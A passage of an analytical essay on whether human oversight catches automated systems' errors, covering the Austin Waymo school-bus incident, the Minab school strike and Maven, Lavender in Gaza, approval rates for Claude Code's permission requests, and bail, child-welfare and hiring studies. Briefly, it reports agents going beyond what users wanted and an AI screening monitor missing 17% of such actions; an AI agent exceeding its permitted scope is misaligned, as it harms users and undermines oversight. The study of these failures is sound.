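The charts didn't clearly reduce reliance on the machine either. Participants agreed with its recommendations 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found the version with charts harder to use. Repeating the experiment with the same number of cases in each condition would show whether the charts make decisions fairer.

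## What the record of deployed systems shows

In experiments, researchers can plant mistakes in a machine's advice and count how many go unnoticed. Nobody has such a count for a system in real use, where a mistake usually becomes known because it hurt somebody, a camera recorded it or an official talked to a reporter. Real incidents still show things that experiments leave out, such as how an outdated record can get past several people who each had a chance to check it.

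### A school bus in Austin

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, according to the preliminary account from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Three cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

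The agent made a mistake of fact and wasn't asked to weigh a child's safety against a delay. The NTSB's account doesn't explain the answer, and in March 2026 the agency was still working out the probable cause. The agent may have misread the picture, pressed the wrong button, or assumed from the passing traffic that the bus wasn't loading. The wording was also ambiguous. It combined two questions, so "no" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Clearer images would help agents read the scene, but an agent could still misunderstand the question.

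A different procedure could have contained the mistake whatever its cause. The car had already stopped, and waiting longer would have taken perhaps a minute, while driving on could have killed a child. When the possible harms are that unequal, it makes sense to require a second agent's agreement before the car moves. Waymo did have one safeguard, its software's ability to reject an agent's answer. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned said their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, but the report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites Austin as a reason to doubt them. A basic weakness of this safeguard is that a car requests help when its software has low confidence, which is also when the software has the least basis for overruling the reply.

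The car had correctly stopped, and the remote agent's answer sent it on, so the incident doesn't fit the usual worry about automation bias, that people defer to the machine. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning. Austin's school district has reported several similar incidents with Waymo cars, and most of those that federal regulators began examining in November happened after the company said it had fixed its software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). We don't know how many of the cars asked for help, so we can't tell how many of these incidents involved a remote agent's mistake.

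### The school in Minab: the public record

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the war with Iran, was far more serious, and the public knows much less about the decisions behind it. The physical facts are fairly well established. The school's land had been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base until a fence separated the two, according to an Associated Press analysis of satellite images and maps in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Airwars, a research group that recorded the names and ages of the dead, reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) that more than 100 schoolchildren died. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of an American-made Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school that day.

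The US government has said little on the record. According to ProPublica, President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran was responsible, but gave no evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a command investigation that would take "as long as necessary", according to Al-Monitor (2026). Three unnamed US officials told Reuters that this was an administrative inquiry, which usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released any findings, and in September a spokesperson said the investigation was still under way.

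The public therefore has no official explanation to check. Nearly everything reported about how the school became a target comes from anonymous sources, and many of the articles repeat one another, so there are fewer independent sources than articles.

### What unnamed officials have said about Minab

Early accounts differed on what the US military thought it was hitting. In a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in March, one person said the military had identified the school building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but didn't know whether the military had mistaken the school for the depot or hit it by accident. The New York Times reported that the investigation's preliminary finding blamed the United States. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), which relays that report,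 Central Command officers had produced the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Later accounts mostly agree that the data were old. They also bear on human judgement, because an analyst had reportedly noticed the change years earlier. In July, 25 senators wrote to Hegseth and the head of Central Command about these reports. Their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) says the analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a digital tool with no connection to the database that planners used to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating that database. The letter relies on press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years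 old.

If the story about the note is true, the analyst judged the evidence correctly and wrote down the right answer, but this saved nobody. Better judgement by the analyst would have made no difference. A procedure for entering the note in the target database, or for holding the target back until someone had dealt with the discrepancy, might have saved the children.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If these accounts are accurate, the platform flagged outdated intelligence but did not block staff from approving targets based on it.

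Ignoring the alerts would be a procedural mistake, and possibly a mistake of moral judgement too. Whoever decided to proceed accepted some risk to civilians in exchange for speed, even if they never thought about this particular building. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and Human Rights Watch argues that the US military's use of such old data shows it failed to do so. How much checking was feasible depends on the number of targets and staff. If reviewing a recent image of a site took half an hour, 50 analysts could have checked 1,000 sites in one ten-hour day. These numbers are hypothetical, but the administration reportedly had weeks to plan, and the reviewers weren't under the time pressure of an incoming missile.

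There were also signs long before the war that the site was a school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the unreleased review. Walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. By 2026, the Pentagon had cut about 90% of the staff in its civilian-protection units, whose job was to notice such signs. Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

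According to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, a US official said the findings were taking so long because the inquiry needed further work after investigators submitted it in April. The official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That explanation fits the leaks, but an official would also say this to defend a delay.

### What part Maven played

The sources disagree most about the Maven software. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology probably hadn't caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said a fixed site like the Minab base would probably have come from a list that people had compiled over decades, subject to review by military lawyers.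 Reviewers would have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the disaster, since even an internet search would have turned up the school.

Klare, by contrast, reports that the site ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, although he too calls AI's role in the strike unclear. According to Erfan, Bloomberg's September report lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. The title of Erfan's article makes a stronger claim than that. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes.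 Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't.

If staff relied on that expectation, they made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. But CNN reported that the targeting platform did display warnings. The two accounts may describe different programs or different kinds of alert. Software can easily calculate that a record is seven years old without detecting that the building in it has become a school. If staff ignored a warning, preventing another such strike requires a system that won't let them continue past one, but if they were waiting for a warning that never came, they need to know what the software doesn't check.

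Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would rule the target out, and flag inaccuracies "that human review missed". Erfan treats the update as a fix for the gap that investigators described. That may be right, but Palantir could have made these improvements even if Maven didn't cause the accident.

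How much the new functions will help depends on what data they can reach, since they could not find a note in a tool that Maven can't read. They might also make reviewers less careful, if staff who used to look at satellite images assume that Maven has already done so. The Pentagon could test the new version on old records of sites that have since changed use, and count how many it flags.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

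During the same war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst who had used AI had misidentified the cargo in an "entirely false" intelligence report, according to a September CNN story described in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). Military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake, which one of CNN's sources thought had "almost started a war".

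The report was wrong about a fact, and the analyst or a supervisor probably also skipped a check, though nobody has said publicly which one. Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias, which seems premature because he also notes that we don't know how the analyst used AI. The software may have invented the cargo and the analyst believed it, or the analyst may have given it bad information and received a polished summary that repeated the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data or pass on their doubts. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where its data came from.

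Somebody caught this mistake, unlike the one at Minab. The analyst's report led to a military operation, which stopped before anyone boarded. Knowing who caught the error would teach us more than knowing who made it. If a planned check found it, the Pentagon should put every such report through that check early. If an officer happened to look at a shipping record, the military was lucky, and the next false report may get through.

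### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The cases so far concern single decisions, but the reports about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used in Gaza, describe the routine approval of targets. According to Keating's summary of reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, Israeli forces often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices early in the war, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The original article, published by Yuval Abraham in April 2024, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that an officer typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

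On those figures, Lavender would have wrongly marked up to 3,700 people. The check could catch a mistake only when the person was a woman or a child, so even an officer who performed it perfectly would nearly always have missed the mistake when Lavender marked a man with no connection to any armed group.

The army had apparently chosen this arrangement knowingly. According to Abraham's sources, it approved the wide use of Lavender's list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found it about 90% accurate. The sources also said the army had set in advance how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill, which in the first weeks was 15 or 20 for a junior militant. If they are right, senior officers made the moral judgement when they accepted that accuracy rate and that limit, and the reviewer had little left to decide. The reviewers relied on the machine because their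 superiors had decided that they should, so automation bias is a poor description of what happened.

The Israeli army disputes most of this. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. The army may be right about its written directives, and the officers may be right about what happened when hundreds of targets a day were waiting. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and how many they rejected, would do much to settle the dispute, but the army hasn't published them.

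### Why incidents don't give an error rate

It is tempting to count cases like these and conclude that human oversight usually fails, or to set a handful of incidents against millions of uneventful decisions and conclude that it nearly always works. Neither inference is sound, because the number of mistakes the public knows about depends on three quantities:

Known mistakes = decisions made × error rate × share of mistakes that become public

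If five wrong answers by remote agents become public, the agents' error rate could be 0.1% or 10%, depending on how many similar questions they answered and what share of their mistakes became public. The rate is 0.1% if they answered 10,000 questions and half of their mistakes became public, but 10% if they answered 1,000 and only one mistake in 20 did.

The share of mistakes that becomes public also varies with the type of mistake. The Austin bus had stop-arm cameras that film any vehicle driving past, so a wrong answer about its signals left evidence outside Waymo's control. A wrong answer about which lane some traffic cones close would usually leave no such evidence. Klare notes that the White House called all of the more than 13,000 targets in Iran legitimate, while reporters found visible destruction of civilian facilities. An error rate calculated by dividing one school by 13,000 strikes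 would count every unexamined strike as correct.

Successful human judgements leave even less evidence. When an officer spots a playground in a satellite image and removes the site from the target list, there is no wreckage or inquiry, and the officer may not even write down the reason. The case of the Chinese ship is a partial exception, but it became known only because aircraft had already taken off as a result of the mistake.

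Comparing harm before and after a military adopts a system can make the counts more consistent, since the same investigators can count the dead in both periods. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in American strikes in Somalia. But changes in the number of strikes, or in the rules for approving them, can also raise or lower the toll over the same period. These comparisons also measure the people and the software together, so they can't show how many of the software's mistakes the people caught.

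### What robotaxi companies told the Senate

Robotaxi companies could calculate an error rate much more easily than an army, because they log every request and can replay the scene. If independent reviewers checked a random 1,000 of Waymo's agents' answers and found five wrong, the company could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 0.2% and 1.2%. But all seven companies refused to tell Markey even how often their remote staff step in, so outsiders know neither the number of decisions nor the number of mistakes. Markey's report treats frequent help as a sign that the cars aren't very autonomous. Frequency alone wouldn't show whether the help was good, and some cars might ask more often because their software is more cautious.

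The companies did disclose where their agents work and which driving licences they hold. Only Waymo had remote staff overseas. They work in the Philippines and make up half of its remote workforce, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. A few Motional agents had no licence because of a physical disability, and every other company's agents had US licences. Markey argues that agents who influence American traffic should have passed an American test. A licence shows that someone once knew the rules of the road, which would matter when an agent has to decide whether a manoeuvre is legal. It is weaker evidence that the agent can read a camera feed accurately, which was the skill needed to answer the Austin question.

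The report also compares latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent:

| Company | Average one-way delay, in milliseconds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas agents | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 | – |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla did not give an average or worst-case delay. A study cited in Markey's report suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for giving advice, and there is no federal standard.

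At 35 miles per hour, the speed limit on the street in Austin, a car travels about 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.9 metres in 250. Those distances are a serious problem for someone steering from another city. For an agent who answers questions, the time spent looking and thinking matters much more, because the same car covers 31 metres in two seconds. Markey's report raises a delayed signal and an agent without a US licence as possible explanations for what happened in Austin. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan, the car was standing still, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off.

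### How often people approve a software agent's requests

Developers of software agents publish the kind of figure that robotaxi companies withhold. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. The company worried that people who approve so many requests stop reading them, and introduced an optional mode in which a second AI model screens commands and blocks those that look dangerous.

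A high approval rate could come from careless users or from careful users whose agent rarely proposes anything harmful. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and users refuse 70. Those 70 could include all 10 harmful requests or none of them. Users also refuse harmless requests, for instance because they would rather do the task another way, so refusals don't show that they were checking for harm.

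If the share of harmful requests is larger than the share users refuse, users must have approved at least the difference. With 7% refused, we can infer from the refusal rate that users missed harmful requests only if more than 7% of requests are harmful, which would mean the agent was alarmingly bad. Users who approved every request would have caught no harmful ones, however carefully they read.

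Developers already have the data to break the figure down by type of request and by how quickly users approve, which would make it more useful. If users approved 99% of requests to read a file but only 60% of requests to delete one, they would be paying at least some attention. If the two rates were the same, or if most approvals came within half a second, users would probably not be reading the requests.

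Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, rather than losing interest. But an interruption can come too late to prevent an action such as deleting files.

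A direct test would present people with known harmful actions and count how many they stop. Anthropic ran this kind of test on its screening model, which missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Showing users the same actions, mixed with ordinary requests, would reveal whether they miss a larger or smaller share.

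## Whether human overrides improve outcomes

A user who blocks every harmful command can still do damage by refusing too many useful ones. Whether overrides help depends on how often they correct the system's mistakes and how often they replace a good decision with a bad one.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, each either right or wrong, and gets 5% of them wrong. Its operator corrects 60% of the wrong decisions but also overrides 4% of the right ones.

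| | Decisions | Overridden | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| System was wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| System was right | 950 | 38 | 38 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 | 58 |

The operator catches most of the system's mistakes, but the overall error rate still rises from 5% to 5.8%. The system makes 19 sound decisions for every mistaken one, so overriding even a small share of the sound ones can add more errors than the operator corrects.

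Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *f* the share of sound decisions that she wrongly overrides. Then:

Final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which means that *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging gives the limit on false overrides:

*f* < *ec* ÷ (1 − *e*)

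In the example, the limit is 0.03 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.2%. When there are only two options, staying below it means that more than half of her overrides must be right, but only 30 of the 68 are.

The limit gets stricter as the system improves. If engineers cut its error rate to 1% and the operator still corrects 60% of its errors, she can wrongly override only about 0.6% of its sound decisions before she makes the results worse.

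This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that the operator can only block strikes, and that a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a needless delay. Preventing 30 wrongful strikes would then far outweigh causing 38 delays, and she could wrongly block up to 32% of sound strikes before doing more harm than good. But choosing the ratio of ten is a moral judgement.

The best field data on overrides come from courts and child-welfare agencies, where software recommends and a person decides. Evidence from courts can show whether people know when to disagree with software, but not whether they can intervene in time. A judge has to decide every case and can read the file first, while an operator overseeing a self-driving car has to notice that something is wrong before intervening, and stopping the car may itself be dangerous.

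### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail decisions made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

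A judge may override the algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

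The researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. The court's rota assigned judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, while others released fewer. The researchers fitted a line to the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if all those defendants had been released.

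Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with an uncertainty range of about 41% to 97%.

The judges seem to have been poor at choosing whom to jail. About 15.9% of the people they released missed court or were arrested again, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants, give or take two points, would have done so if everyone had been released. The jailed defendants were therefore, if anything, less likely to miss court or be arrested again than those the judges released. Releasing everyone would still have raised the total from about 13.2 to 14.7 such cases per 100 defendants, because the judges released only 83% of them.

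The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This doesn't seem to be luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience and politics. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, and no other background clearly mattered.

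Restricting overrides to the best judges would be difficult because they are hard to identify. The average judge in the study released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, the margin of error on that judge's rate is about 3 percentage points either way, more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. A court would need years of data before it could fairly tell an individual judge to stop overriding.

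The judges may have been pursuing other goals, such as keeping violent people off the streets even if more defendants missed court, although the law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each type of misconduct weighted by its estimated cost to society, and 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar for defendants of different races and ages.

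However, these judges worked in poor conditions for human judgement. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The findings are therefore more relevant to a child-welfare screener working through a queue of case files than to a judge who has heard a defendant at length, as individual justice seems to require.

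### A trial in which the judge beat the score

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing decides whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a promise to return. In a random half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from the trial, about 40% of those enrolled.

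They counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then got into trouble, or demanded bail from someone who would have behaved without it. Errors of the second kind can't be observed, but random assignment makes it possible to compare their number with and without the score. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge releases 600 people who behave and 150 who don't. With it, the judge releases 615 who behave and 145 who don't. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released, so releasing 15 more of them means 15 fewer needless demands for bail. Together with the five fewer bad releases, that makes 20 fewer errors, even though the total in each group is unknown.

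In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to the number of errors and didn't change many decisions. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in 24% when the judge had. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that the judge had become better at knowing when to disagree, either in cases where the score recommended bail or in cases where it didn't.

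Following the score in every case would have been worse, because it would have led to many more needless demands for bail. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and following its decisions would have been worse for the same reason. Newer models might do better, but a court would have to test them.

The two studies tested different things, which may explain why the algorithm beat most judges in one and the judge beat the algorithm in the other. Angelova and colleagues matched the algorithm's release rate to each judge's, so they measured who was better at ranking defendants by risk. In Dane County, the researchers did not adjust the algorithm, which recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge working alone. Most defendants behave when released, so a harsher policy requires bail needlessly more often, even if it ranks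 people well. The judge may therefore have done better by being more lenient, and the algorithm might have done as well with a more lenient cut-off.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It cites a review of 22 studies that reported small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

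### Child-welfare workers and a broken score

The strongest case for human discretion comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault sometimes caused the software to display the wrong score. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores workers had seen with the ones they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

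This was like the planted-mistake test, except that the mistakes were not planted and the test involved experienced staff and real families. The workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. But the main comparison was with the corrected score, so it shows that the workers resisted a broken tool, not that they improve on a working one.

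In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of decisions in the same county. If the agency had followed the algorithm, the gap between the shares of black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9. In interviews, the workers said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for factors the algorithm couldn't include.

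A smaller gap may not be an improvement. The workers were correcting an injustice if the algorithm gave black children higher scores because their families had more contact with public services and therefore more records. But if some of those children were in greater danger, the agency may have left them without help. The effect on accuracy was less clear than the effect on the gap, and the study compared the workers' decisions with a policy of automatic decisions that the county hadn't adopted.

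Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial in another American county, in which teams screening reports saw an algorithm's score for some children but not for others. Access to the score reduced hospital visits for injuries by about 30%, though the size of the effect is uncertain because such injuries are rare. Hospitals record injuries whether or not an agency has investigated the family, so the trial avoids much of the problem of missing outcomes that makes bail so hard to study.

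Grimon and Mills suggest that the score let workers concentrate more on details of the allegation that the algorithm didn't use, which would mean that both the workers and the algorithm contributed. But the trial compared workers with and without the score, so it is better evidence that the score helped workers than that their overrides improved on it.

### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Lawmakers often hope that a human reviewer will stop a system from discriminating. In 2025, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an ordinary AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

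Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, though still affected by their own biases. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and indicated that they needed guidance on when to override. Reviewers may not reject unfair recommendations if their managers have never told them that unfairness is a reason to do so.

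The results were more encouraging at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters look for people to contact about vacancies. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 of these searches between 2023 and 2025. Each time, an AI system offered a list of 100 people, and the recruiter could use it or go straight to a manual search. The site hid names, photographs and gender. The researchers divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share of men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this measure.

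| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate of contact ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| AI system alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list first | 0.85 |

Recruiters who looked at the list made fairer choices from it than the AI's ranking would have produced. Their choices had a ratio of 0.79, and the people they then found themselves had a ratio of 0.88. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts".

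That conclusion may be too strong, because the recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 could therefore reflect the kinds of jobs in each group. It is also unknown who got the jobs. The main ratios compare everyone in the database, whatever their qualifications, so a search for plumbers would look biased if few women had trained as plumbers.

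The gap between the AI system and the recruiters is larger and harder to dismiss. The ratio also rose as the recruiters looked more closely, from 0.69 for everyone whose details appeared on the screen of a recruiter who had skipped the list to 0.81 for the people that recruiter contacted. These recruiters may have done better than the professionals in the European experiment partly because they could search for alternatives instead of only accepting or rejecting advice.

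### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

A person can improve on an algorithm if she has relevant information that it lacks. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a model that predicted judges' own release decisions from facts also available to the risk algorithm. Comparing a judge's performance with that of the model of her decisions shows whether what she adds to those facts is useful or just noise. The best judges did better than the model, and the others did worse.

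The better and weaker judges had the same reports, so they differed in which details they took seriously. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings from court staff, such as one about a threat to a victim. In a survey, they also placed more importance on race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, drug use and money. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

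The operator with the failing delivery robot could phone the shop behind the fire exit and learn a fact that the system lacks, rather than act on a bad feeling about the street. An organisation could ask anyone who overrides the system to name the fact it lacked. Over time, the organisation could work out which facts tend to justify an override, add those to the system, and warn staff about those that don't.

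People also need to find out when they were wrong, and bail judges hear about only some of their mistakes. A judge will probably hear about it if someone she releases commits a crime, but she never finds out that someone she jailed would have behaved. Suppose she jails 100 people whom the algorithm would have released. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 14% of such defendants would get into trouble if released, so if she picked them at random, about 86 of the 100 would be jailed unnecessarily. She would see no sign of this and might well conclude that caution works.

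Laboratory evidence suggests that feedback improves people's predictions. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that untrained volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. But they told the volunteers after each answer whether it was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people did considerably worse in later studies without immediate feedback, conditions closer to a judge's.

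A robotaxi company could use its recordings to give agents such feedback. Reviewers who don't know what an agent decided could judge the recorded scene, and the company could then show the agent both her needless stops and her dangerous approvals.

Fear of blame can influence overrides too. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, separately from any effect of the prediction behind it. This fits the idea that judges feel safer being lenient when they can point to an algorithm's recommendation.

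Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, report that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they faced re-election. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Watching operators more closely may therefore change how often they override without improving the overrides.

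### When the outcome leaves out the ethical question

Each of these studies has to choose a measure of a good outcome, and that choice can settle the moral question without anyone discussing it. In Dane County, counting errors equally implies that a needless demand for bail is as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues checked how much this assumption mattered. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable to the score only if a needless demand for bail was at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the judge was preferable if a needless demand was at least about a third as bad as the crime. Someone who thinks that preventing one violent crime is worth ten needless demands for bail would find the comparison inconclusive.

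Sentencing in Virginia shows how a measure can leave out a value altogether. In 2002 the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. Those rated least likely to reoffend were recommended for probation or a shorter term instead of the usual sentence. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just on either side of the cut-off, who were almost identical apart from the recommendation. Those who qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for leniency received it.

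The researchers then compared changes in sentences for these offences with changes for offences the score didn't cover. Overall imprisonment stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time. One reason is that the score wasn't very informative, since even under ideal conditions predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

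Judges were also lenient towards young people, who had high scores because youth is one of the best predictors of crime. After the state introduced the score, the chance of imprisonment for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with the 15 points it would have risen if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

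Giving a 19-year-old with a high risk score a lighter sentence is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people are less able to control themselves and so less to blame. On that view, many of these overrides were right regardless of how many defendants reoffended. The bail results are harder to excuse this way, because the bail judges, unlike Virginia's sentencing judges, could not lawfully consider blame.

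The same discretion also allowed unfairness. In the courts where the score had most influence, the gap between sentences for black and white defendants grew, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. Virginia could have protected young people more evenly by writing leniency for them into the recommendations, for example with a more generous cut-off for anyone under 23. Judges could still have departed from the recommendations, but young black and white defendants would have started with the same allowance.

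## How written rules fare in unforeseen cases

A more generous cut-off for defendants under 23 would still fit some people badly, because a calculating 22-year-old would benefit and an immature 24-year-old wouldn't. Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that all rules have this problem. A rule singles out cases by an easily recognised feature, such as age, because that feature usually goes with something the rule-maker cares about, such as immaturity. The rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses cases its purpose gives reason to cover.

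The Texas school-bus law is meant to let children cross safely. But it also makes drivers wait when the stop arm has jammed on an empty road, and it doesn't protect a child getting out of her father's car.

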